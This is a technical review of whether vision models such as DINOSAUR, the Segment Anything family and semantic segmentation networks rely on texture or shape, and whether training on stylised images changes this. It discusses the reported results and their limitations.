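Slot models that reconstruct pretrained features instead of pixels, such as DINOSAUR, may gain much less from splitting patterned objects. Suppose the light and dark patches of a horse have pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8 but feature values of 0.50 and 0.55, because the features depend mainly on both patches belonging to a horse. The best single value for both patches is then off by only 0.025. At the same noise level as before, splitting the horse would lower the reconstruction loss by only about 0.03 nats per patch.

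The benefit of reconstructing a pretrained network's features depends on the network. If an unfamiliar texture changes those features too, the slots receive a misleading description of the object, and reconstructing it accurately won't help.

Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, tested whether slots computed from pretrained features make robots more robust. They compared a policy that used features from a frozen DINOv2 directly with one that used ten slots computed from those features. The slot model is called DINOSAUR\* when trained on COCO photographs and DINOSAUR-Rob\* when trained on robot videos. The table gives the success rate under each kind of change.

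| Visual input | Simulation, new textures | Simulation, new lighting | Simulation, added clutter | Real robot, new textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features | 27% | 52% | 39% | 8% |
| DINOSAUR\* | 48% | 71% | 21% | 29% |
| DINOSAUR-Rob\* | 36% | 65% | 46% | 44% |

Slots clearly helped with new textures but did not solve the problem. DINOSAUR-Rob\* succeeded in 76% of attempts on ordinary simulated scenes, and its success rate fell by more than half with new textures. All three models did worse with new textures than with new lighting, although the two changes were not matched in size.

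The real-robot results come from 12 attempts at each of four tasks, so with new textures DINOSAUR\* succeeded about 14 times out of 48 and DINOv2 about 4 times. The difference is large, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

Success rates also can't show whether the masks were correct. A robot may fail even if every object has a good mask, because its policy has never received slots like these. Chapin and colleagues inspected the masks in cluttered scenes and found slots that mixed the added objects with the target or the gripper. Raising the number of slots from 10 to 20 increased the success rate in clutter to 60%, but lowered it on ordinary scenes from 76% to about 61%, possibly because the extra slots split objects into parts.

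*Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) also found that a slot model on pretrained features beat all the alternatives under new textures and lighting in the same simulator. In that study, ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, was surprisingly resilient to new textures on the real robot, but it succeeded in only 10% of such attempts in the later study by Chapin and colleagues. The advantage of slots therefore seems more reproducible than the ranking of the other methods. *STORM* (2026) also reports that slots make frozen DINOv2 features more robust, but its overall OOD results combine new textures with new lighting and added objects.

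*Better Slots, Better Worlds* tested changes in appearance, but not in texture. Its two-dimensional task changed the colour, size and shape of objects and the colour of the background. Its three-dimensional task changed the colour and size of a cube, the colours of the robot and the floor, the camera angle and the lighting. The robustness it attributes to pretrained features is therefore robustness to these kinds of change.

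There is less evidence about the masks themselves. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) applied a model trained on COCO photographs to ClevrTex without further training. In its example images, the masks closely follow the objects despite the unfamiliar materials, but examples can't show how often such transfer fails.

*Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (2025) trained models on the main ClevrTex set, then scored their masks on the set with new materials and shapes. Its own model beat all the others, including DINOSAUR, on every score. However, all of these models had been trained on textured objects, and a ranking on the new materials alone doesn't show how much accuracy any of them lost.

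## Does the Segment Anything Model depend on texture or on shape?

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) learned from about 1 billion masks on 11 million images. Unlike the slot models, it does not have to reconstruct images, so splitting a patterned object into light and dark parts does not help it. *Understanding Segment Anything Model* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) describes SAM as biased towards texture, whereas *TextureSAM* (Cohen, Meivar and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, SAM 2, as biased towards shape. The two groups gave the models different tasks and meant different things by "texture" and "shape".

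### From a click to a mask

SAM's image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, and its prompt encoder turns the user's point or box into vectors too. A small mask decoder combines them and outputs a grid of numbers, which SAM scales up to the size of the picture. Pixels with a number above 0 form the mask. Because a click can be ambiguous, the decoder outputs three candidate masks. SAM can therefore outline a horse without labelling it as a horse.

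SAM also has an automatic mode that segments a whole image without user input. The software places a regular grid of points over the image, produces masks for each point, and discards duplicates and any masks that change a lot when the cut-off moves slightly above or below 0.

Meta released the current version, SAM 3.1, on 27 March 2026. SAM 3 had already added text prompts such as "a player in white". SAM 3.1 mainly speeds up tracking of several objects in a video, so results for SAM 3 on single images probably apply to it as well. Most of the experiments on texture used SAM or SAM 2.

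### Does a mask survive a new texture?

In *Robustness of SAM*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) restyled whole photographs with AdaIN and compared SAM's point-prompted masks before and after. They took 45 pictures from each of five styles, which gave 225 versions of every photograph. The mean IoU was 0.75 for suprematism (abstract paintings made of flat geometric shapes), 0.70 for photorealism, 0.69 for cartoons, 0.68 for paintings and 0.61 for naturalism. They considered this robustness commendable.

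The reference masks were SAM's own output on the unaltered photographs, not human labels, so the scores measure SAM's consistency rather than its accuracy. A mistake that SAM made on both versions of an image would not lower the score. If SAM outlined only the seat of a chair in the original and the whole chair in the restyled version, the IoU would be low even though the new mask might be better. This may partly explain why chairs averaged only 0.57 over the five styles while bears averaged 0.81.

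The average IoU over all five styles was 0.69. A mask with that IoU would pass only four of the ten thresholds that COCO uses for AP, so whether the result is "commendable" depends on the standard. Qiao and colleagues report no scores for images at $\alpha=0$, so stylisation artefacts may account for some of the loss.

Other kinds of image damage had similar effects. At the highest of five severity levels, the largest SAM model had an mIoU between 0.68 and 0.88 for 14 of 15 common corruptions, such as noise, fog and JPEG compression, and 0.37 for zoom blur. These tests used different photographs and the automatic mode, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that SAM is unusually sensitive to style transfer.

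In *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models* (2024, published at WACV 2026), Zhang, Konz and colleagues ran a more controlled test on 484 objects from the Pascal photographs. They removed each object, filled the hole with a diffusion model and put the object back. Then they restyled the images at eight strengths with the optimisation method of Gatys and colleagues, using a collection of plain textures as styles. They gave SAM a tight box around the object and two points on the background. SAM's IoU fell as the style got stronger.

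In this experiment the object also became harder to distinguish from its surroundings. Zhang, Konz and colleagues measured this with a score they call textural separability. They took features from the first layer of a standard image classifier, some from inside the object and some from a narrow band just outside it. They then trained a simple statistical model to tell the two groups apart and used its accuracy on held-out features as the score. Stronger style transfer steadily lowered the score because the object and the background took on the same texture. The drop in SAM's performance is therefore evidence that camouflage is a problem for it, but not much evidence about how it handles unfamiliar textures that leave the border visible.

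SAM did better on severely warped objects than on objects with their natural shape. If SAM needed a familiar outline, warping should have lowered its score. The researchers attribute the improvement to greater texture contrast between the warped object and the background.

Liang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on SAM 3 by repainting only the object. The model scored just a few points lower than on objects with their original texture. Together with the other results, this suggests that SAM can usually segment an object with a new texture if the object still looks different from its surroundings.

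### Which cue wins in a conflict?

In their cue-conflict study, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues first gave SAM several versions of one photograph of a cat. Turning the cat into a black silhouette on white removed the texture of its fur, but the mask stayed almost the same. The mask got worse when only an outline was left, with the same surface on both sides, and worse still on an edge map.

They also made a version with a texture border but no outline, using stripes on one side and a checkerboard on the other. Both patterns alternate rapidly between colours, so there is no clear colour contrast where they meet. SAM's mask for this version was nearly as good as its mask for the photograph.

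The conflict images combined a texture border in the shape of one object with the drawn outline of another. In one image, the change of pattern forms an airplane and the outline forms a bird. People easily see the bird, but SAM masked the airplane, although the bird's outline affected the mask where the two overlapped. Most of the other examples had the same result. The paper shows only example masks and gives no scores, so it is not clear how often or how strongly SAM follows the texture border over the outline.

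The name "texture bias" is also misleading here, because the airplane has a shape too. SAM could follow either of two outlines, one marked by a change of pattern and the other by a thin line. The experiment suggests that SAM relies more on a difference between two surfaces than on a line drawn across a single surface. This is a sensible rule for photographs, where a line with the same surface on both sides is often a crack, a seam or a shadow.

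The study also defines texture broadly. It counts the black inside of a silhouette and the white outside as different textures, whereas most other work would call this a difference in colour. Its conclusion is therefore about surface appearance in general. It doesn't show that SAM needs to recognise a particular texture such as fur, and the silhouette test suggests that SAM doesn't need to.

### Does SAM find a border that only texture marks?

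Cohen and colleagues tested whether SAM 2 would mask an area with a single texture, such as a pebble beach next to sand, as one region, even though each pebble has its own outline. They used two datasets in which the true masks follow changes of texture. The Real-World Textured Dataset (RWTD) has 256 photographs, each divided into two regions. The Synthetic Textured Masks Dataset (STMD) consists of artificial images that contain textures but no objects.

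SAM 2 often broke a textured region into many small masks. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as shape bias, because the masks tend to follow the individual elements of a texture. Another possible explanation is that SAM 2 segmented the images more finely than the annotators did. A pebble is a valid object, and a grid point that lands on one doesn't indicate whether the user wants the pebble or the beach.

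#### Texture replacement and fine-tuning

To make SAM 2 segment whole textured regions, Cohen and colleagues trained it further on images from ADE20K, a large collection of scenes with detailed masks. They gave the objects new surfaces using compositional neural textures, a method that describes an image as a collection of soft blobs. Each blob has a position and an appearance vector. The procedure has four steps:

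1. Cut the photograph into overlapping patches, encode each patch as blobs, and merge all the blobs in their original positions.
2. Encode a texture picture in the same way. The pictures come from a set of 5,640 textures in 47 categories, and objects in the same photograph get textures from different categories as far as possible.
3. For every blob centred inside an object's true mask, mix its appearance vector with that of a randomly chosen blob from the texture.
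4. Decode all the blobs into a new picture.

Let $f_c$ be the appearance vector of a blob in the object and $f_t$ that of a blob in the texture. The mixture is then

$$\tilde f=(1-\eta)\,f_c+\eta\,f_t$$

so $\eta=0$ adds no new texture and $\eta=1$ replaces the old one completely. The equation in the 2025 paper has the two weights the other way round, which contradicts its own text and example images. The supplement to the 2026 version confirms that the objects are fully retextured at $\eta=1$. As with AdaIN, the image at $\eta=0$ already contains stylisation artefacts.

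The blobs keep their positions and only their appearance changes, so the stored masks remain valid. However, a blob centred just inside an object may extend slightly past its border.

Cohen and colleagues trained two versions of the resulting model, TextureSAM, both starting from a small version of SAM 2. They trained one on mild changes, with $\eta$ up to 0.3, and the other on the full range, up to 1.

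#### Results and changed settings

With SAM 2's default settings, TextureSAM returned no masks for most images. Cohen and colleagues therefore doubled the grid points per side from 32 to 64, raising the total from 1,024 to 4,096. They also lowered the stability threshold from 0.95 to 0.2, so that far fewer masks were discarded. For a fair comparison, they ran the original SAM 2 with both settings.

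The table gives mIoU. The "merged" scores were computed after joining all predicted masks that have at least half of their area inside the same true region.

| Model | RWTD | RWTD, merged | STMD | STMD, merged | ADE20K, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2, default settings | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| SAM 2, new settings | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| TextureSAM, mild | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
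| TextureSAM, strong | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2026) report gains of 0.20 on RWTD and 0.18 on STMD in *Decoupling Shape and Texture in SAM-2 via Controlled Texture Replacement*, the version published at WACV. These gains match the differences between the better TextureSAM model and SAM 2 at its better settings, which were the default ones on RWTD and the new ones on STMD. If both models used the new settings, the gain on RWTD would be 0.33.

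Fragmentation drastically lowers the unmerged score. In one photograph of a bear, the predicted pieces had an mIoU of 0.0009, which rose to 0.9652 after merging. Once the pieces are merged, SAM 2 with the new settings does as well as TextureSAM on RWTD and better on STMD. TextureSAM's advantage is therefore that it groups the pieces into whole regions without a separate merging step.

The merged scores are not enough to establish that SAM 2 finds the texture borders and merely adds too many others, because merging uses the true masks, and very small pieces score well however they were made. Suppose a program ignores the picture and cuts it into squares 10 pixels wide. If a true region fills the left 95 pixels, its border runs through the middle of a column of squares. The merging rule adds that whole column to the region, and the merged IoU is still 0.95.

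#### The cost on ordinary scenes

On unaltered ADE20K scenes, mild texture training lowered SAM 2's merged score from 0.65 to 0.55, and strong training lowered it to 0.40, a 38% drop from the original. Cohen and colleagues regard the merged score as the most relevant one for this test and acknowledge a trade-off. The drop under strong training is a large loss for anyone who also wants to segment ordinary objects.

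The true drop in performance could be smaller or larger. Merging favours models that produce many small pieces, so TextureSAM may lose points just because it produces fewer masks. But TextureSAM was trained on scenes from this collection, so it might lose more on photographs from elsewhere.

The 2025 results also lack an important control, a SAM 2 model fine-tuned on ADE20K *without* new textures, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from them. ADE20K's masks often cover entire walls or trees, so training on them could teach SAM 2 to return larger regions even if the textures were unchanged. On RWTD the mild version beat the strong one, so more texture replacement did not help on photographs.

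The 2026 version adds tests on aerial photographs, satellite images of Dubai and microscope images of steel. TextureSAM nearly doubled SAM 2's mIoU where the annotated borders matched changes in texture. This result makes it less likely that the improvement is specific to RWTD and STMD, though only about 23 of the steel images had masks to score against.

### Is the texture information missing or unused?

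SAM 2 might fragment a gravel path because its features don't represent gravel as a single texture, or because the features contain this information but later steps fail to use it. In *Where Does Texture Evidence Live in SAM*, Orenstein, Cohen Zada and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations. Two of the researchers had also worked on TextureSAM.

They left SAM 2 unchanged and took its coarsest grid of image features. A standard clustering method sorted the feature vectors into two groups, which served as the segmentation, without any training or prompts. In another approach, they trained a small model to choose and join SAM 2's automatic masks. The table gives the ARI on four sets of images. Each image in the last set joins two textures, with a diffusion model used to soften the seam.

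| Method | RWTD | ADE20K crops | STLD (synthetic) | Softened seams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1, default masks | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| TextureSAM | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| SAM's masks, joined by a trained model | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Clustered SAM features | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Simple clustering of SAM 2's features beat TextureSAM on three of the four sets, so those features do contain information about texture regions. The comparison favors clustering, however, because the number of regions is set to two in advance. SAM 2 and TextureSAM have to determine the number, and SAM 2's typical mistake is to find too many.

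SAM also often produces a mask close to the texture region, but it has no rule for preferring that mask. When Orenstein and colleagues used the true regions to pick the best single mask for each RWTD photograph, the ARI was 0.81. No real system can choose this way. Still, this score is better evidence that SAM can produce such masks than the merged scores of Cohen and colleagues, because a single good mask can't come from merging tiny pieces.

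Orenstein and colleagues also clustered the features of SAM 3. Its ARI on RWTD was 0.70, close to SAM 2's 0.75, but on STLD it was only 0.19, compared with 0.69 for SAM 2. Averaging over flipped versions of the image raised SAM 3's STLD score to 0.62, which suggests that its features also encode position and that the clustering had partly grouped them by location. SAM 3 therefore seems to retain much of the texture information, but there is no sign that it represents texture better than SAM 2.

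*Sub-Semantic Image Segmentation* (Cohen Zada, Orenstein and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM 3's ability to follow text prompts. In its system, Detecture, a language model describes each texture in the picture in words, such as "weathered granular gray surface". A small trained network converts the language model's internal vector for each description into a prompt for SAM 3, whose image encoder and mask decoder stay unchanged. Each pixel goes to the description with the highest score, so the masks can't overlap.

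Detecture performed best in a comparison that included SAM 3 alone and TextureSAM. This supports the view that SAM 3 can outline a texture region if the prompt specifies the right one. But the language model also determines how many regions there are, and the system learned during training what counts as a region, so the result doesn't isolate SAM 3's contribution.

### When a shape looks like a texture

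SAM also seems to make the opposite mistake. Given a box around a dense network of branches, it tends to fill the gaps and return one large region. Its average IoU is only about 0.05 on retinal blood vessels and about 0.2 on roads in satellite images. Zhang, Konz and colleagues suggest that SAM mistakes the dense branches for the texture of a rounder object.

They measure how tree-like an object is by its contour pixel rate, the share of its pixels that lie within a few pixels of the border:

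$$\mathrm{CPR}=\frac{\text{number of contour pixels}}{\text{number of object pixels}}$$

With their usual setting, a solid square 100 pixels wide has a rate of 0.15, because only a strip 4 pixels wide along each side counts as contour. A blood vessel 8 pixels wide has a rate of 1, because no part of it is more than 4 pixels from the edge.

A controlled test used the outlines of vessels and roads, enlarged to the same size, and filled the object and the background with two different textures. Each outline appeared with seven pairs of textures, and a majority vote over the seven predictions gave the final mask, so one unlucky pair is unlikely to have determined the result. The rank correlation between contour pixel rate and IoU averaged −0.92 over six models, where −1 would mean that a more tree-like object always got a worse mask. The models included two versions of SAM 2 and two of HQ-SAM,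 a variant designed for thin structures.

The correlation was −0.79 on real images, excluding antennas and wires, for which it was weak. Textural separability correlated with IoU at 0.65, so objects that blended into their surroundings generally got worse masks. The researchers averaged over small groups of similar objects before calculating these correlations, which may be weaker for individual objects.

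Fine-tuning on up to 1,024 difficult images raised the average IoU but did not remove the correlation, even on the training images. Zhang, Konz and colleagues think this suggests a fundamental limitation. However, they trained only the mask decoder, with the image encoder frozen. If the encoder had already blurred the branches together, no decoder could have separated them. Other models, trained from scratch, did not get sharply worse on tree-like or low-contrast objects, so the difficulty is not inherent in the images.

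### Where the findings still conflict

Most of the disagreement about SAM's "bias" comes from comparing different tasks. The same model can keep its mask of a bear when the bear's texture changes, follow a change of pattern instead of a drawn line, and divide a beach into pebbles.

The results on dense patterns are harder to reconcile. Cohen and colleagues found that SAM 2 splits a textured region into its elements, while Zhang, Konz and colleagues found that SAM and SAM 2 merge the elements of a branching object into one region. Both studies included SAM 2, so the model version can't explain the difference, but the prompts might. A box around a tree indicates the size of the expected object, which a grid point on a pebble doesn't do. Giving SAM 2 a box around each region in RWTD would be a simple way to test this. If SAM 2 then stopped splitting the regions, the cause would be the automatic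 mode rather than a general preference for shape.

The experiments with artificial patterns also conflict. SAM followed the border between stripes and a checkerboard, but SAM 2 did very badly on STMD, where only texture separates the regions. The stability filter is partly responsible. SAM 2's merged score on STMD rose from 0.16 to 0.78 with the new settings, so by default it had left most of the image without any mask. But its unmerged score was still only 0.17, which the filter can't explain. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues looked at single masks for a handful of images, while Cohen and colleagues scored every mask that SAM 2 returned. The stripe and checkerboard images would need scores too before anyone could measure the disagreement.

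Orenstein and colleagues attribute SAM's errors to the way it selects and combines masks, because its features already separate the textures. Zhang, Konz and colleagues suspect the image encoder. Both could be right, because they studied structures of different sizes. The original SAM divides its input into patches 16 pixels wide, so a vessel 8 pixels wide never fills a patch. Features that average over a patch could help group gravel into a path but also merge a vessel with the tissue around it. Patch size can't be the full explanation, though, because SAM filled fewer gaps when thin branches were far apart.

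## Does training on stylised images make segmentation less dependent on texture?

TextureSAM was trained on images of objects with replaced textures so that it would group pixels by texture more often. Most researchers who train on restyled images want the model to rely on texture less. If a model is trained on roads and horses rendered in the brushwork of many paintings, the surface no longer indicates what an object is, so the model has to use something else, such as the outline.

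Testing the model on more stylised images wouldn't show whether training has made it less dependent on texture, because it may only have become used to the style-transfer network's output. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that doesn't use style transfer.

### Measuring dependence on texture

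Heinert and colleagues make two altered copies of the test images, one with most of the texture removed and one with most of the shape removed, and compare a model's scores on the two copies.

They remove texture with edge-enhancing diffusion, which lets colours spread between neighbouring pixels in thousands of small steps. The colours spread at full strength along an edge, but across it the strength is only

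$$g=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+|\nabla u|^2/\kappa^2}}$$

where $|\nabla u|$ is the local change in brightness per pixel, measured after a slight blur, and $\kappa=1/15$. With black as 0 and white as 1, a change of 0.02, as in the grain of asphalt, gives $g=0.96$, so the grain soon disappears. A change of 0.5, as between a white car and a dark road, gives $g=0.13$, and the car keeps its border. Broad black and white stripes have equally strong edges, so they survive too, while an object with a faint outline may dissolve into its background.

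To remove shape, Heinert and colleagues scatter random points over the picture and assign each pixel to the nearest point, which divides the picture into irregular Voronoi cells. They fill each cell with a piece from a random place in the same picture and move the labels along with the pixels. This breaks up roads and buildings, but small objects can survive whole. Pictures in Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes, are 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so with 128 cells the average cell has the area of a square 128 pixels wide. They noticed that a network still recognised traffic lights and signs in the shuffled pictures, so part of the "texture" score comes from the shapes of small objects.

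Let $Q_S$ be a model's mIoU on the smoothed images and $Q_T$ its mIoU on the shuffled ones. The cue-decomposition shape bias is

$$S_{\text{cd}}=\frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s+Q_T/t}$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the averages of $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ over a reference group of networks. For Cityscapes they are 25.99 and 36.43. A model that scores 20 on smoothed images and 40 on shuffled ones has

$$S_{\text{cd}}=\frac{20/25.99}{20/25.99+40/36.43}=\frac{0.77}{0.77+1.10}\approx0.41$$

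A value of 0.5 means only that the model has the same balance as the reference group, which mixes convolutional networks and transformers. Heinert and colleagues interpret lower values as texture bias and higher values as shape bias, but the value depends on which models are in the group. The same model would score 0.48 if the constants were the averages for the nine convolutional networks alone (18.9 and 35.2). The measure also does not reflect the overall level of the scores, so a much worse model with scores of 10 and 20 would still get 0.41.

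### Transformers and convolutional networks

The table shows some of the networks that Heinert and colleagues tested. The two mIoU columns are for Cityscapes, out of 100.

| Network | Backbone | mIoU, smoothed | mIoU, shuffled | Shape bias, Cityscapes | Shape bias, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | Convolutional | 15.4 | 36.6 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| DeepLabV3+ | Convolutional | 17.9 | 34.6 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
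| Mask2Former | Convolutional | 21.1 | 32.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Mask2Former | Transformer | 39.7 | 41.9 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| SegFormer | Transformer | 39.2 | 40.0 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SETR | Transformer | 39.1 | 29.1 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

On Cityscapes, all eight transformers scored above 0.5 and all nine convolutional networks scored below it. The transformers scored higher because they did far better on smoothed images, averaging 39.3 against the convolutional networks' 18.9. They did not ignore texture, since they also averaged slightly more on shuffled images, at 38.5 against 35.2.

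The division is much less clear on ADE20K, where Mask2Former had a slightly higher shape bias with a convolutional backbone than with a transformer. OCRNet, with a small convolutional backbone, had a shape bias of 0.46 on Cityscapes and 0.59 on ADE20K, the highest value on that dataset. So a network's shape bias depends on the data as well as the design.

Networks with more shape bias also tended to keep more of their mIoU on images damaged by noise, blur, low contrast and similar corruptions, with a rank correlation of 0.81 on Cityscapes. The mIoU on smoothed images alone predicted robustness about as well (0.76 on Cityscapes and 0.85 on ADE20K), which suggests that robustness depends more on how well a network uses shape than on how poorly it uses texture. This pattern did not hold for high-pass filtering, which leaves only fine detail and where the correlation with shape bias on Cityscapes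 was −0.14.

These networks also differ in size and pretraining, so the correlation can't show that shape bias causes robustness. A better test is to keep the architecture the same and change only the training images.

### How much can a model learn without texture?

Mütze and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images that contained only some of the usual information, then tested them on ordinary images, except for the model trained on grey images, which they tested on grey images. They used Cityscapes, scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, and PASCAL Context, a set of everyday photographs with a label for nearly every pixel. The table gives the mIoU of their convolutional networks.

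| Training images | Cityscapes | CARLA | PASCAL Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2 | 75.7 | 45.5 |
| Original, grey | 64.2 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| Smoothed, in colour | 42.2 | 61.5 | 31.3 |
| Texture mosaics, in colour | 20.1 | 56.5 | 17.8 |
| Edge maps | 13.4 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| One pixel at a time, in colour | 11.3 | 15.6 | 4.9 |

Colour added almost nothing when shape and texture were both available. Without texture, the models still learned a lot, but they scored 14 to 23 points lower. Training on stylised images should lower scores by a similar amount if it makes the original textures useless to the model.

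Training on smoothed images worked better than training on mosaics on all three datasets, though the comparison favours the smoothed images. A smoothed street scene still has the road at the bottom and the sky at the top, while a mosaic places its classes at random, so the model trained on mosaics couldn't learn where each class usually appears.

Some of the loss also occurs because a model trained without ordinary photographs is then tested on them. The edge-map model scored only 13.4 on Cityscapes photographs, but 55.8 when Mütze and colleagues converted the test photographs into edge maps too. That is higher than the 48.5 that the smoothed-image model scored on smoothed images. Outlines evidently contain enough information to segment a street scene fairly well, but a network trained on them can't extract them from a photograph by itself.

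In the CARLA scenes, shape was more useful near the borders of regions and texture was more useful further inside them. The smoothed-image model labelled 70% of pixels near a border correctly, compared with 48% for the mosaic model. Further inside, the mosaic model labelled 90% correctly and the smoothed-image model 83%. On the two sets of real photographs, the smoothed-image model was better in both places. The researchers attribute this difference between CARLA and the photographs to CARLA's limited stock of textures, which makes a surface's texture a reliable sign of its class.

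They also trained a small network to weigh the two models' predictions at each pixel. On CARLA, this combination reached an mIoU of 78.1, slightly above the 75.7 of a model trained on the original images. Using only one of the two sources of information therefore leaves out something useful.

### Stylising whole pictures or random cells

Stylised training data has been used for object detection since at least 2019, when Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues published *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They restyled COCO photographs with AdaIN at full strength, using a random painting for each, and called the result Stylized COCO. They wanted detectors that would cope with snow, fog and noise. Earlier work had found that training on one kind of image damage did little for other kinds, so they looked for a more general change to the training images. They tried training on the stylised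 images alone and on the stylised images together with the original photographs.

The project page of the *robust detection benchmark* lists results for Faster R-CNN, a box detector. With stylised training data, it kept 58.9% of its AP on damaged COCO images, compared with 50.2% without. On Cityscapes, the share rose from 33.4% to 47.4%. The benchmark's 15 kinds of damage do not include stylisation.

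Hamscher and colleagues applied the idea to semantic segmentation and also measured shape bias. They divided each training picture into 4, 8, 16 or 32 Voronoi cells and gave each cell the style of a different painting. In other versions they restyled the whole picture with one painting, or left some of the cells unchanged. The cell boundaries don't follow the outlines of objects, so one half of a car may have the style of a Monet and the other half that of a Picasso, with a sudden change of texture across the door, but both halves are still labelled "car".

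They trained a convolutional network, DeepLabV3+, and a transformer, SegFormer, from scratch, so that pretraining could not bias either one. The table shows the average mIoU over three training runs on Cityscapes. Only one of these models, included for comparison, was trained on smoothed images.

| Model | Training images | Ordinary | Smoothed | Shuffled | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | Original | 74.4 | 19.9 | 29.8 | 0.48 |
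| DeepLabV3+ | One style per picture | 59.9 | 32.9 | 13.8 | 0.77 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 16 cells, all stylised | 63.4 | 41.4 | 15.9 | 0.79 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 16 cells, half stylised | 71.1 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 0.66 |
| DeepLabV3+ | Smoothed | 52.4 | 56.2 | 15.1 | 0.84 |
| SegFormer | Original | 67.8 | 32.5 | 24.5 | 0.65 |
| SegFormer | One style per picture | 59.2 | 43.5 | 14.5 | 0.81 |
| SegFormer | 16 cells, all stylised | 56.7 | 39.0 | 15.2 | 0.78 |

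Full stylisation raised the shape bias of DeepLabV3+ by about 30 points, from 0.48 to 0.77–0.79. SegFormer started higher and gained up to 16 points. By this measure, stylised training makes segmentation less dependent on texture and nearly closes the gap between the two architectures.

Shape bias can rise because a model gets better with shapes or worse with textures, and here both happened. With 16 stylised cells, DeepLabV3+'s mIoU doubled on smoothed images and fell by almost half on shuffled ones. The change on smoothed images alone would have raised its shape bias to 0.66, and the change on shuffled images alone would have raised it to 0.64. For SegFormer with one style per picture, the same calculation gives 0.71 and 0.76, so getting worse with textures contributed more than getting better with shapes. That loss is unsurprising because the model was never trained on real textures, such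 as those of asphalt or leaves.

The improvement on smoothed images may also have a less interesting cause. AdaIN's decoder loses fine detail, so stylised training pictures may resemble the smoothed test pictures more than ordinary photographs do. Training on photographs passed through the encoder and decoder without a new style would show how much this matters, but Hamscher and colleagues did not include such a training set. The lost detail doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because going from one style per picture to 16 cells raised DeepLabV3+'s score on smoothed images from 32.9 to 41.4, although both versions used the same decoder.

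### The cost on ordinary photographs

DeepLabV3+ lost 11 points of mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes images when trained with 16 fully stylised cells. SegFormer lost about 9 with one style per picture. The losses were larger on PASCAL Context, where DeepLabV3+ fell from 52.3 to 39.9 with one style per picture and to 36.1 with 16 cells. More cells helped DeepLabV3+ on street scenes but not on everyday photographs.

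The change in IoU differed widely between classes. On Cityscapes, IoU fell by 1 point for roads and 2 for cars, but by 26 each for buses and motorcycles and 30 for trains. These last three classes are rare, but mIoU gives each of them as much weight as roads. The result for trains also varied a lot between training runs.

On PASCAL Context, the score for sheep fell from 54.3 to 32.6 with one style per picture, while bicycles lost only 2 points. Hamscher and colleagues suggest that models rely on wool to recognise sheep. This is plausible, but boats lost just as much, and most boats have no distinctive texture. Water lost 27 points and sky lost 16. Style transfer also changes colours, and a model that can no longer recognise water by its colour or ripples may have more trouble recognising the boat on it.

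Leaving some cells unstylised reduces the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. With half of the 16 cells stylised, DeepLabV3+ lost only 3.3 points of mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes images and still had a shape bias of 0.66. This kept a bit more than half of the gain in shape bias with less than a third of the loss in mIoU. With a quarter of the cells stylised, the model lost 2.5 points and had a shape bias of 0.61. However, mIoU varied by about 3 points between runs, so the difference in mIoU between these two versions may be due to chance.

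The 2019 detectors lost even less accuracy. With stylised training data, Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 36.3 to 34.6 on undamaged COCO images and from 36.4 to 36.3 on Cityscapes. People who need a segmentation model for ordinary photographs therefore have little reason to train it on stylised images alone.

### Does less texture bias make models more robust?

Hamscher and colleagues damaged the Cityscapes test images in five ways: lower contrast, random noise, blur, high-pass filtering and phase noise, which scrambles the positions of patterns without changing their strength. Their robustness score is the average mIoU on the damaged images divided by the mIoU on the undamaged ones. Training with 16 stylised cells raised DeepLabV3+'s score from 27.08 to 53.91 out of 100, and training with four raised SegFormer's from 32.54 to 57.80.

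A model can improve this score just by getting worse on undamaged images, because the score is divided by the model's mIoU on those images. For DeepLabV3+ this effect is small. Multiplying its scores by its mIoU on undamaged images gives an average mIoU on damaged images of about 20 points before stylised training and 34 after. If that average had stayed at 20, the lower mIoU on undamaged images would have raised the score only to about 32.

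The same calculation for SegFormer gives a rise from 22 to 34, but the starting value is less certain. It depends on a robustness score of 32.54, which is also SegFormer's reported mIoU on smoothed images, so one of the two may be a copying error. The robustness score is more doubtful because the smoothed mIoU agrees with the published shape bias.

Models with a higher shape bias were not always more robust. DeepLabV3+ trained with one style per picture had a shape bias of 0.77, almost as high as with 16 cells, but was about as fragile as the model trained on original images. Training on smoothed images produced the highest shape bias of all but made this network only slightly more robust.

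One possible reason is that a model can still use texture to find borders when a whole picture is restyled. The road and the car both get new surfaces, but those surfaces usually still differ. In a picture made of cells, many changes of texture run straight through objects, and a model that treats them as borders will make mistakes. However, SegFormer was most robust with one or four styles per picture, so this explanation would have to be specific to DeepLabV3+.

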